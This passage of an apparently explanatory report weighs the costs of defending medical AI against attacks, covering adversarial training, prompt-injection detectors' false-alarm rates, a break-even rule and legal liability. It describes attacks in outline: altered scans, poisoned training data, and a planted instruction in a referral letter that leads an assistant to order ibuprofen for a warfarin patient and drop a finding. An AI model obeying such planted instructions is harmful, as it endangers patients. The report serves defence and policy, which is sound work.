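These losses are easy to overlook because developers often publish a defended model's accuracy without the figure for the same network left undefended. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies the missing figure for 184 published models that recognise everyday photographs. The average gap ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four benchmarks. About half of these comparisons used a closely related network instead of the same one, and the exact matches alone gave a range of 4 to 14 points. Bunzel suggests a company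 might accept a 2-point gap as an "insurance premium" but find a model with a 10-point gap unusable. A hospital can make that judgement only if the developer supplies both figures, measured on the same patients.

Adversarial training also takes more computing. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, used seven steps to search for the worst change to each training image, and Mouton and colleagues used ten. Each step needs about as much computing as an ordinary training update, so training takes roughly 8 to 11 times as long. The developer pays for the extra computing once per version, which adds little to the price of a scan if hundreds of hospitals use the product.

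Randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of each image, takes a lot of computation every time someone uses it. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for the standard method on everyday photographs of up to 100,000 runs and about 110 seconds per image on one older graphics card. An emergency department couldn't wait that long for every slice of a chest CT. The time depends on how large a guarantee the hospital wants. The 688 runs that certified a radius of 0.58 in the earlier example would take less than a second at the same speed, and the full 100,000 would raise the radius only to about 0.95.

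Researchers have also found ways to speed up certification. Park and colleagues train a second model to predict the outcome of the vote in a single run. Its certified accuracy came within 0.84 points of the standard method's, and the computation it saved made up for the extra training after about 100,000 images. However, its guarantee assumes that new images resemble the ones used to calibrate it, and images that an attacker has altered may not. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes another method that makes certification nearly ten times faster.

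### False alarms and the time they take

For language models, false alarms are a bigger drawback of detectors than computing time. *PIShield* (2025) timed nine detectors of prompt injection, and the slowest took about a second per input. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured how often 15 detectors raised false alarms by replaying attack-free office, banking and travel tasks, in which an AI agent uses software tools and reads the results. The table gives results for five of the detectors, in percent. For the last column, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of harmless results.

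| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Harmless tasks stopped | Attacks caught at 1 percent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 |

PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible attack score. The detectors with the most false alarms here were also the worst at catching attacks, so a buyer doesn't have to accept one problem to avoid the other. Published scores are a poor guide to choosing a detector. PIGuard caught 95 percent of attacks on a benchmark that supplied part of its training data, and ProtectAI v2 rarely flagged ordinary emails and web pages. Liu used fixed attacks, so the detectors would catch fewer attacks from someone who had studied them.

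A task stops if the detector flags any result the task needs. The tasks averaged 3.5 results each, and if the detector flags each result with probability 0.301, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.699^3.5, or about 71 percent, close to the 69 percent Liu measured. Hospital assistants may read many more documents per task. If a summary draws on 20 notes and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of notes, 18 percent of summaries will trigger a false alarm.

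None of these tasks were medical. In the tests by Sakib and colleagues, screening with Prompt Guard 2 left accuracy on clean exam cases unchanged, which suggests few or no false alarms. Real notes may trigger more. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a layered defence wrongly flagged 5.7 percent of harmless documents, mostly ones with language resembling instructions. Discharge letters often contain such language, for example telling the next doctor to stop a drug before surgery. A hospital should therefore test a detector on its own letters before buying it.

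Nobody appears to have measured how much clinician time these alarms take. If checking one takes five minutes, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of 100,000 scans a year would take up 83 hours, and one that wrongly flags 30 percent would take up 2,500 hours, more than a full-time job. Staff would stop reading the alarms long before that point. Davy Preuveneers, who works on security at KU Leuven in Belgium, told Help Net Security in *If you can’t patch a medical device, change everything around it* that a detector nobody trusts is worse than none.

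### Validation, and who bears the errors

Defending a model changes it, so someone has to test it again before patients depend on it. That takes more cases than most hospitals expect. Suppose a hospital tests the new version on 100 diseased scans and it catches 90. The margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the test couldn't reveal a 3-point loss. With 1,000 diseased scans, the margin falls to about 2 points. Testing the old and new versions on the same scans would take fewer scans, but still hundreds.

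An average can also hide a loss that falls mostly on a few patients. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites evidence that adversarial training widens the differences in accuracy between categories of image. It also says that correcting a model's bias against an under-represented group can make that group easier to attack. The evidence about image categories may not apply to groups of patients. As a hypothetical example, a defence could make a model miss 30 more cases among 1,000 patients with disease, 9 from a majority of 900 and 21 from a minority of 100. Sensitivity (the share of diseased cases the model catches) would fall by 3 points overall, but by 1 point for the majority and 21 for the minority.

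Medical models often perform unequally across patient subgroups even without a defence, and *One Size Fits None* (2025) recommends routine checks of each subgroup. For a defended model, it is useful to compare each subgroup's accuracy before and after the defence is added. Some subgroups have few cases, so hospitals may need to pool their results.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Researchers disagree about whether robust models have to be less accurate. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises both positions, including the work of Tsipras and colleagues, who showed that accuracy and robustness conflict for some kinds of data.

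A simplified version of the argument, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a scan has one clear sign of disease that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, and 100 faint patterns that are almost useless alone but right 99 percent of the time when combined. To do better than 90 percent, a model has to follow the faint patterns when they disagree with the clear sign. An attacker can then reverse all the faint patterns with changes that nobody would notice, and the model will give the wrong answer even when the clear sign is right. A model that ignores the faint patterns resists this attack, but it can't get above 90 percent.

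Mouton and colleagues tested whether medical images contain useful patterns of this kind. They altered each training image slightly so that a model mistook it for a randomly chosen category, then gave it that wrong label. To a pathologist, the slides would look unchanged and mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images still classified 59 percent of genuine tissue slides correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing. It must have learned from patterns that people can't see, so a model that doesn't use them loses useful information.

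In other studies, the loss was small or absent. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on unattacked chest X-rays, although it did reduce accuracy on unattacked ultrasound images. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find small cylinders in CT scans of a plastic test object. Adversarial training cut the success rate of one strong attack from about 50 to 7 percent without harming performance on the task.

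Developers have also found ways to reduce the loss of accuracy, such as training on additional unlabelled images. *TASER* (2026) reports that an extra penalty during adversarial training raised a combined robustness score by an average of 6.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. *Active machine learning approach to adversarial training improves trade-off* reports gains in both accuracy and robustness on standard collections of everyday images.

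The favourable medical results come from easier tests. The X-ray model chose among three answers and Balli and colleagues' model looked for cylinders in plastic, whereas the tissue slides had nine categories. Only two of the 184 models in Bunzel's comparison beat their undefended counterparts, each by 0.4 points. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, concludes that adversarial training rarely restores a model's original performance. So a buyer should expect some loss of performance unless the developer shows otherwise.

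Whether the loss of accuracy is permanent probably depends on the task. Experts who can read an image reliably show that a reader can be both accurate and hard to fool with invisible changes. The loss is more likely to be permanent where software outperforms experts by using patterns they can't see.

Adversarial training may also help where nobody attacks the model. When Mouton and colleagues blurred images, added noise or changed the contrast, adversarially trained models were 60.9 percent accurate on eye scans, against 27.7 percent for ordinary models, and 45.8 percent accurate on tissue slides, against 24.9 percent. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found less benefit on X-rays with altered contrast, where training on images of varied contrast worked better. A clinic with poor equipment should ask for a model trained on varied images before it pays for an adversarially trained one.

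### A rule for deciding

A defence is worth adopting when the harm it prevents is greater than the harm and expense it causes:

A × b × H > C + E

A defence breaks even when A = (C + E) / (b × H), where A is the number of attacks a year that would succeed without it, b is the share of those attacks it blocks, and H is the average harm done by one of them. C is the yearly cost of running the defence, and E is the harm done by the errors it adds. C, E and H must be in the same unit, such as dollars or missed cases.

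In an invented example, a hospital's model reads 100,000 scans a year, 1,000 of which show disease. Adversarial training lowers the model's sensitivity by 3 percentage points, so the model misses 30 more cases a year. The training also blocks 80 percent of attacks, each of which would otherwise hide one case of disease. If running costs are negligible, the defence is worth adopting only if at least 38 attacks a year would succeed without it. Nobody has publicly confirmed such an attack on a clinical model.

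The break-even point can also be expressed as a share of cases. Dividing the 3-point loss by 0.8 gives 3.75 percent, so attackers would have to hide more than 3.75 percent of all diseased scans, whatever the size of the hospital. The number of attacks needed depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Harmful attacks needed per year |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| No loss of sensitivity, but running costs equivalent to 2 missed cases | 3 |
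| Sensitivity falls by 12 points instead of 3 | 150 |
| The defended model also wrongly flags another 1 percent of healthy scans, each a hundredth as harmful as a missed case | 50 |
| Attackers know the defence, which then blocks only 4 percent of attacks | 750 |
| A radiologist catches 90 percent of the cases that attackers hide and half of the extra misses | 188 |

The 4 percent is plausible, because a chest X-ray detector did about that badly against an attack that Levy and colleagues designed to evade it. The value of b should always come from a test with this kind of adaptive attack.

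The last row shows how a radiologist changes the decision. If the radiologist caught the same share of the errors caused by attacks and the extra errors made by a robust model, the answer would still be 38. But an attacker can make software miss a tumour that is obvious to a person, while a robust model's extra errors are probably mostly on difficult scans, which a radiologist may also misread. A hospital with good radiologists therefore has less reason to give up accuracy for robustness.

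### The same rule for an insurer

An insurer's claim checker is different because people routinely manipulate claims. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2,000 of 100,000 claims a year are manipulated and each one costs the insurer $1,000 if it gets through. A defence that blocks 80 percent of them saves $1.6 million. If it also wrongly holds up an extra 3 percent of the 98,000 honest claims, that is 2,940 claims, which cost $147,000 to sort out at $50 each. The defence would therefore break even at about 184 manipulated claims a year, less than a tenth of the number the insurer receives.

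That calculation leaves out the harm to patients. If delaying an honest claim does more than $544 of harm on average, the defence does more harm than good, and a delay in cancer treatment could easily do more harm than that. The insurer can avoid most of this harm by paying for urgent care first and reviewing the claim afterwards. But it has an incentive not to count the harm, because it keeps the savings while patients bear the delays.

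An alarm is also more likely to be correct at the insurer than at the hospital. A detector that catches 80 percent of manipulated claims and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones would raise 1,600 true alarms and 980 false ones at the insurer, so most alarms would be worth investigating. In a hospital with 10 attacks among its 100,000 scans, a detector with the same error rates would raise 8 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

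### When nobody knows how many attacks to expect

One objection to the rule is that it depends on A, which nobody knows. A result based on an invented figure for A would look calculated but would still be a guess.

In many cases, a hospital doesn't need to estimate the number of attacks, only to judge whether it is likely to exceed the break-even number of 38 a year. The defence can wait if the number is clearly lower, and is justified without a precise estimate if the number is clearly higher, as it is for the insurer.

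A hospital can also estimate how often scans are altered by checking the digital signatures on a random sample. If it checks 10,000 scans and finds no tampering, the true rate is very probably below 3 in 10,000 (a standard statistical rule divides 3 by the number checked), or 30 in 100,000. That is fewer than the 38 attacks needed, even if every altered scan hid a case of disease. The check finds only changes made after the scanner signed the image, and the hospital should repeat it because the rate may change from year to year.

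Attacks may also come all at once. An intruder who controls the archive could hide disease in every scan, which would make an average of a few cases a year misleading. If nobody noticed for a year, the accuracy loss in the example would be worth accepting when the chance of such an intrusion is above 3.75 percent a year, or about once in 27 years, which some hospitals might think plausible.

But counting the scans the model flags each day makes the attack much less damaging. The model in the example should flag nearly three diseased scans a day, so the chance of three days without any flag is below 1 in 1,000. A hospital that watches the count would notice a mass attack within days. If each intrusion lasted only three days, the defence would be worth its loss of accuracy only if the hospital suffered at least four or five intrusions a year. The count wouldn't reveal an attack on one chosen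 patient.

Counting flags is a low-regret measure, one worth having even if attacks turn out to be rare. Such measures add few or no clinical errors, so E is close to zero and the break-even number is tiny. To use invented figures again, suppose signature checks and access logs cost $20,000 a year and block 80 percent of attacks, each of which would do $500,000 of harm. They break even if one attack would otherwise succeed every 20 years. Many low-regret measures also help against ordinary break-ins, which are common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* cites research by the security firm Proofpoint in which 93 percent of healthcare organisations had at least one cyber-attack in 2025, with an average of 43 each.

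If a defence does reduce accuracy, a hospital could ask the developer for a robust version of the model, test it, and run it in the background without showing its answers. The hospital could then switch to it if the signature checks begin to find altered images. This takes computing time and some validation, but patients continue to get the more accurate model until the switch. The switch would come too late for the first victims, so this approach suits settings where a person can still catch errors.

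### Five places of use

In hospital imaging where a radiologist also reads the scans, the most likely attacker is an intruder or insider who can change stored images. The radiologist may catch the error, and a later scan or the patient's symptoms may reveal it, though a missed clot can kill within hours. The hospital should first buy protections around the model: signature checks, encrypted image traffic, prompt software updates and a daily count of flags. It should choose the triage model with the best accuracy on unaltered images, and pay for robustness only if the developer shows that the loss in that accuracy is close to zero.

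The protections also have to work without extra steps for staff. Preuveneers points out that hospitals leave ward computers logged in for a whole shift because a delay can harm a patient, and that people work around controls that get in their way. Signature checks avoid this problem because software can do them automatically.

**Autonomous screening in a clinic.** Some software reads retinal photographs and decides who needs a specialist without a doctor looking at the image. Possible attackers include clinic staff, if the clinic earns money from referrals, and patients who need a clean result for a job. Both can influence the picture before the camera digitally signs it. If the software misses disease, the patient may not be checked again until the next screening, and any sight lost in the meantime is lost permanently.

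In a clinic where no radiologist corrects the model's errors, both the accuracy lost to a defence and the damage an attack can do matter more. The clinic should first pay a specialist to re-read a random sample of the "healthy" results. If someone had used invisible changes to hide disease in 100 patients' images, a 2 percent sample would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample would also reveal ordinary errors. The clinic should also send uncertain images to a person, and a robust model is worth a small loss of accuracy in this setting.

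In claims processing, the attacker is often the billing office. The harm is mostly financial and the insurer can recover the money, except when a refusal delays treatment. A robust model is worthwhile here if a person reviews refusals quickly, but random audits should come first because they can deter manipulation as well as detect it. If a manipulated claim gains $1,000 and a caught one costs the provider $25,000, auditing about 4 percent of claims is enough to make cheating unprofitable, provided that audits reliably spot it. Auditors need the original medical records because a false claim can look correct.

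The people who could profit from attacking a public chatbot include sellers of remedies who plant text on web pages, and anyone who controls a browser extension that rewrites the user's messages. Their attack can reach many patients at once. Nobody checks the chatbot's answers before patients see them, and a dangerous drug combination may do permanent damage. The company should first impose hard limits, such as blocking the chatbot from recommending any drug or combination on a fixed list of dangerous ones, and keep it from prescribing or ordering anything. It should also restrict which websites the chatbot can consult for treatment advice.

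Filters are harder to justify at this scale. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of a million conversations, 10,000 people go without an answer, and some of them may have an emergency. A safer design would cut off outside text and drug advice in flagged conversations but still tell users when to call an ambulance. Sakib and colleagues' separate check would cost around $2,000 for a million conversations of similar length, but a compromised browser could also alter the patient findings the check relies on.

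**Old or implanted devices that cannot be patched.** Infusion pumps, scanners and monitors can stay in use for 15 to 20 years, as the security executive Sher Baig noted in the Infosecurity Magazine report. Many contain no AI but supply readings to AI models, and some older AI products run on them. The most likely attacker is an intruder moving through the hospital network, who may have no interest in the device itself. Changing a pump's dose could kill a patient before anyone notices.

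A hospital often can't change a device's software without a new certification, so it has to change the device's surroundings. Preuveneers recommends separate network zones, connections only to the machines a device needs, and time-limited, recorded remote access for the manufacturer. Monitoring should be passive, because an active scan can crash fragile equipment. Old devices usually communicate with the same few machines in the same way, so changes are easy to spot. A program can also check whether a reading is physically plausible before passing it to a model.

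Implants are harder to isolate because patients take them home, but the clinic can still protect the computers that program them and the service that receives their data. Replacing an implant requires surgery, so the risk of the operation counts against replacement, and a theoretical weakness alone would rarely justify it.

The table summarises the five settings.

| Setting | Likely attacker | What the attacker can change | Can the harm be undone? | Buy first |
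|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital imaging with a radiologist | Intruder or insider | Stored images | Often, if someone notices quickly | Signature checks, software updates, daily count of flags |
| Autonomous screening | Clinic staff or patient | The picture as it is taken | Often not | Random re-reading by a specialist, human review of uncertain images, then a robust model |
| Claims processing | Billing office | The claim and its supporting images | Mostly, apart from delayed care | Random audits against the records, then a robust model |
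| Public chatbot | Sellers of remedies, or whoever controls the user's browser | Web pages or the user's messages | Not always | Hard limits on drug advice, no power to act, restricted sources |
| Devices that cannot be patched | Intruder on the network | Settings and readings | Often not | Network zones, limited remote access, passive monitoring |

Most of the first purchases are outside the model, so they don't make it less accurate.

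### Does a more expensive model resist better?

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (March 2026) suggests that a hospital could not reliably avoid these choices by paying for the most expensive language model. Lopez, Everett and colleagues tested eight language models, in 21 versions with different amounts of reasoning, on 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. In one condition, each case came with a colleague's list of possible diagnoses that left out the correct one, along with poor suggestions for what to do next.

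The misleading colleague lowered the rate at which models listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o, which was moderately priced, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with the most reasoning lost nothing. Lopez and colleagues found that price alone was a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model lost. Without a colleague's input, the cheapest open models were the least accurate, but spending beyond a modest price didn't reliably improve accuracy.

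Longer reasoning helped in some cases. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points with more reasoning, but Claude models given a very small reasoning budget did worse than with none. Lopez et al. simulated a mistaken colleague, not an attacker, so the results are only indirect evidence about prompt injection. The companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed. A hospital should still test each model on misleading notes before buying it.

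The cheapest remedy tested was to add a sentence to the colleague's notes saying that the writer was unsure. It recovered the lost diagnoses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash without reducing the benefit of good advice. A more expensive remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the share of the colleague's potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32.1 percent to 5.3 percent. However, it also removed 20.5 percent of the helpful steps that an expert had suggested, and it costs 20 times as much to run. That could be reasonable for a few high-risk decisions, but not for every letter a hospital summarises.

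### What small and rural providers can afford

A small hospital can't retrain a model, and it can't check one properly on its own. If it sees 50 diseased scans a year and its model catches 90 percent of them, the margin of error on that figure is about 8 percentage points either way. It therefore has to rely on the developer's tests or pool its cases with other hospitals. It should ask for accuracy before and after the defence is added, results under an adaptive attack, and results for patients like its own.

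A rural hospital can still afford many of the low-regret measures, because they are often settings in products it already has. It can turn on signatures if its scanner supports them, remove old accounts, separate scanners from office computers, and block an AI assistant from sending email or placing orders. Rob Demain, who runs the security company e2e-assure, told Infosecurity Magazine that most healthcare organisations should start with basic coverage of their equipment, since they can't protect machines they can't see. For a rural hospital, that may mean a complete list of its devices and who can connect to them, and perhaps a monitoring service shared with neighbouring hospitals.

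Some clinics have no network to protect. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, studied models that look for malaria in blood samples on portable microscopes, for places with few trained microscopists. To fit such a device, they compressed a model to about a quarter of its size, which lowered its accuracy by only 0.11 points, to 97.9 percent. Compression did not provide the protection against attacks that some researchers had hoped for, and a multi-step attack by someone with full access to the model cut accuracy to zero. When the attacker had to develop the attack on a different model, accuracy fell only to 81 percent, so keeping the model file private gives some protection until someone steals a device.

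Hasan and colleagues note the ethical dilemma of weighing theoretical attacks against accurate diagnosis for current patients. In a malaria clinic, the rule fairly clearly favours the most accurate model that fits on the device, because few people have a reason to falsify a villager's blood test and a missed infection can kill. If the clinic has money left for safety, it could pay a microscopist to re-read a random sample of slides, which would catch attacks and, far more often, ordinary mistakes.

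## Who should answer for preventing an attack?

Many of the cheapest protections work only if a particular party acts. For example, only the hospital can turn on digital signatures at its scanner, and only the developer can make the triage software check them. If neither does so and an intruder alters a scan undetected, both could have done more. The attacker is the most to blame, but may be unknown, abroad or unable to pay. So the practical question is which of the other parties has to prevent the attack, and answer for it if they don't.

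Lawyers, economists and doctors' groups have proposed several tests for deciding who is responsible for preventing harm. The tests mostly give the same answer for simple accidents, such as a surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient, but do so less often for attacks, which tend to pass through several parties' systems before reaching the patient.

### Six tests of responsibility

One way to assign responsibility is by control, so that whoever runs the weak point answers for it. A hospital runs its image archive, so it answers for who can change the images. This test is easy to apply and seems fair to most people, but a party can control something without understanding it. For example, a hospital decides whether its AI assistant can send email, but may not know why that matters.

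Another test is what each party knows. A party that knows of a risk has to act on it or at least warn the others, so a developer that knows its model misreads slightly altered images should tell its customers, even if it can't fix the problem. If only actual knowledge counts, developers have a reason not to test their models, because a developer that never tries an adaptive attack never learns how badly its defence fails. Courts usually deal with this by also counting what a party should have known.

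Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. This favours holding liable the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a simpler test, in which a court would ask only who was best placed to compare those two costs and act on the answer. The developer of a medical AI model can usually make that comparison, but a hospital can't if it has seen only the model's accuracy on inputs that haven't been attacked.

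The Hand formula is a test of negligence. In a 1947 ruling about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. The rule for adopting a defence, A × b × H > C + E, is the same comparison with more terms. In the invented example of signature checks and access logs, the protections cost $20,000 a year and save an average of $400,000 per attempted attack (80 percent of $500,000). A hospital that skips them is therefore negligent if the chance of an attack is above 5 percent a year.

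Unlike Calabresi's test, Hand's applies to each party separately, so several parties can be negligent, or none. Following common practice is also a weak defence for hospitals under Hand's approach. In 1932 he held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs carried them at the time. By that reasoning, a hospital can't excuse itself by showing that other hospitals also ignore image signatures. Courts have been more lenient with doctors, whom they usually judge by what competent colleagues do.

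Strict liability makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, however careful the manufacturer was. The manufacturer can spread the cost across all its customers, and the patient doesn't have to prove who was careless. The patient does still have to show a defect, and an attack on a model doesn't obviously make the model defective. A car isn't defective because someone cut its brake lines, but a model that changes its diagnosis when an image changes by one grey level looks more like a lock that opens with a paper clip, which probably is defective.

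Medicine has long held clinicians responsible for the final decision. In *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, a 2024 policy paper, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, accepts that doctors are ultimately responsible for choosing and using medical products appropriately. It adds that doctors who plead ignorance of an AI system will probably have a weaker defence in court. This gives patients someone to hold to account, but an attacker can change things that the doctor never sees.

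### An insider alters scans in the archive

Suppose a technician alters chest scans in a hospital's archive so that the triage model misses clots. Most of the tests point to the hospital, which runs the archive, decides who can write to it and can log changes at little cost. If it had left shared passwords in place for years, it would almost certainly be negligent by Hand's formula. The developer can reasonably reply that it can't see the hospital's network and so can't know that a technician's old login still works.

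The developer still has a smaller role, because no hospital can make the developer's software check signatures. Adding that check might cost $200,000 (an invented figure), or $400 each across 500 hospitals. The hospital is therefore the least-cost avoider for access to the archive, and the developer is for the signature check.

Strict liability and the radiologist's final responsibility both depend on how the technician altered the scan. If the technician added noise too faint to see, the clot is still visible, so a careful radiologist should find it, and a lawyer could argue that the model is defective. If the technician used an image generator to erase the clot, the model correctly reported what the image showed, and no radiologist could have done better.

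Holding the developer strictly liable for every altered scan would also weaken the hospital's reason to guard its archive. The developer would raise its price to cover the claims, so hospitals that guard their archives well would help pay for attacks on those that don't.

### A supplier's training data was already poisoned

In this case, an attacker plants false medical text on web pages that a model supplier uses for training. A developer buys the model and uses it to build an assistant for doctors, which recommends a dangerous dose.

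If responsibility follows control, it falls on the supplier, although the supplier doesn't control the web. Knowledge is divided between the supplier, who knows where the data came from, and the developer, who knows what doctors will ask. Probably neither knows that the data has been poisoned.

Who the least-cost avoider is depends on facts that nobody has yet measured. Suppose the supplier could trace and screen its data for $3 million, and each of 50 developers building on its model could test it for $200,000, or $10 million in total. If both methods worked equally well, the supplier should do the work. But screening is unreliable against careful poisoning, as the tests of 11 data-level defences showed, and a supplier can't easily test for uses it doesn't know about. If screening stopped 20 percent of such attacks and the developers' tests stopped 80 percent, the supplier would pay $150,000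 for each percentage point of attacks stopped and the developers would pay $125,000. The developers would then be the cheaper avoiders, even though they had nothing to do with the poisoning.

Possibly nobody would count as negligent under Hand's formula. The poisoned models in the New York University experiment did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a supplier, a developer and a hospital could all have run the usual tests in good faith and missed the poisoning. The patient would then bear the whole loss. This is the best argument for strict liability, under which the developer that sold the assistant pays the patient and then tries to recover the money from the supplier. The developer may not recover it if the supplier released its model free under a licence that disclaims responsibility. But the developer chose that model and can insure against the risk more easily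 than the patient can.

Making the clinician responsible for the final decision does little to prevent subtle attacks. A doctor should notice a dose ten times too high, but can't notice that an AI assistant is slightly biased towards one drug over another across thousands of patients.

### A planted instruction misleads a hospital's assistant

Several parties can each control something an attack needs, as in the case of the woman on warfarin whose referral letter contained planted instructions. The referring clinic controlled the computers the attacker used, the hospital set the assistant's permissions, the developer decided how the assistant handles outside text, and the supplier trained a model that follows instructions it finds there.

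Responsibility depends partly on who knew about the risk. Suppliers and developers have known about prompt injection for years, but a small hospital buying its first assistant may never have heard of it. The developer should at least have warned the hospital.

The least-cost avoider differs for each of the three harms. The developer can best prevent the theft of the record, because it can build the separation between reading and acting once for all its customers. The hospital can best stop the ibuprofen order, because it holds the woman's real medicine list, but only if the developer has built a way to consult that list. Nobody can reliably prevent the sentence about the lung shadow from being left out. Searching the original letter for words like "nodule" costs so little that skipping it might count as negligence, but a hospital that ran the search and still missed the sentence would have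 done what it could.

The traditional rule about clinicians works fairly well for the ibuprofen order. A doctor who signs an order for high-dose ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin has made a well-known mistake, whoever drafted the order. The rule works badly when the assistant leaves something out of a summary, unless hospitals expect doctors to reread every letter it has summarised.

| Test | Insider alters scans | Supplier's data was poisoned | Planted instruction in a letter |
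|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Hospital | Model supplier | Clinic, hospital, developer and supplier |
| Knowledge | Hospital for access, developer for the model's weaknesses | Supplier for the data, developer for its use | Developer and supplier |
| Least-cost avoider | Hospital, with the developer adding signature checks | Supplier or developer, depending on whose tests work | Developer for design, hospital for permissions and drug list |
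| Hand formula | Hospital, if it skipped cheap protections | Possibly nobody | Whoever skipped a cheap limit |
| Strict liability | Developer, if the model was defective | Developer, who may recover from the supplier | Developer, if the assistant was defective |
| Clinician's final responsibility | Radiologist | Doctor who followed the advice | Doctor who signed the order |

The bottom row lists a doctor in every case because the rule doesn't depend on where the attack happened. That makes the rule simple for a court to apply, but it does little to prevent attacks, since the doctor can't secure an archive or retrain a model.

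### What the doctors' groups want

The parties tend to favour whichever test puts the duty on somebody else. The AMA, the most active of them, has held since 2019 that liability should fall on those best placed to know an AI system's risks and to avert or reduce the harm. This combines the knowledge test with one close to Calabresi's. The AMA also holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and carry insurance.

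On 13 October 2026 the AMA applied the same idea to AI agents. Its non-binding framework advises health care providers to assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm, as Kallur explained in the National Law Review. These criteria are sensible but can point to different parties, as they do for the poisoned model, and providers then have to decide which criterion matters most.

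A brief on liability followed later that month. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief gives doctors, developers and health care organisations separate duties and argues that doctors shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harms largely outside doctors' control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also objects to developers' indemnity clauses.

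Under an indemnity clause, a hospital can agree to pay the developer's losses. The hospital then pays even if a court finds that the developer should have built in a hard limit, so the developer has less reason to build one. One argument for such clauses is that the hospital accepts the risk in return for a lower price, and that two informed parties can divide risks better than a court. This argument is reasonable for a large hospital group with its own security team, but much weaker for a clinic that has never heard of prompt injection. In both cases, the patient has not agreed to the arrangement.

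On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, went further. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA now wants laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Hospitals, insurers and others who require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy would also protect doctors who decline to use a tool or follow its advice, and would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable for defective products.

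The AMA's best argument is about the data a system receives. In its example, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to check it. An attacker who alters a scan or adds a false note deliberately puts the doctor in the same position.

In a survey the AMA (2026) published in March, 81 percent of doctors used AI in their work, and respondents ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would make them trust it more. But a rule that protected doctors whether they followed a tool or ignored it would give them less legal reason to check its output carefully, and the doctor's review is the last defence against some attacks, such as the ibuprofen order at a hospital with no automatic interaction check. It would be more reasonable to excuse doctors for problems they couldn't have seen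 and hold them responsible for those visible on the screen.

The AMA also wants doctors to keep making the final decisions. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". People who insist on making the final decision usually have to answer for it. In an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors argued instead that AI is or soon will be better than doctors, and that keeping doctors in the loop may lead to worse outcomes. That may be true of ordinary cases, but during an attack the doctor may be the only part of the system that the attacker hasn't reached.

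In Britain, Medical Protection, a not-for-profit that supports doctors and other health professionals in legal disputes, describes a similar dilemma. A doctor may face a negligence claim for rejecting a sound AI recommendation, but may also become the "liability sink", the easy target for damages, for following an unsound one, despite having little control over the system. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, quotes this argument and partly accepts it.

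Medical Protection wants the law changed. In England and Wales the strict rules on defective products generally don't cover standalone software, so an injured patient there mostly has to prove negligence. Phillips, writing for a firm whose clients include technology companies, is wary of putting all the blame on the manufacturer. A negligence claim lets a court consider everyone involved, including whoever in the hospital chose the tool, so it could find fault with both a careless buyer and a developer who made exaggerated claims. Phillips also points out that patients have no say in which tools a hospital uses, and may find that the company behind one is abroad or insolvent. The drawback of this flexibility is that nobody yet knows what standard a court will apply, because courts have decided hardly any cases.

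### Hospitals and AI companies

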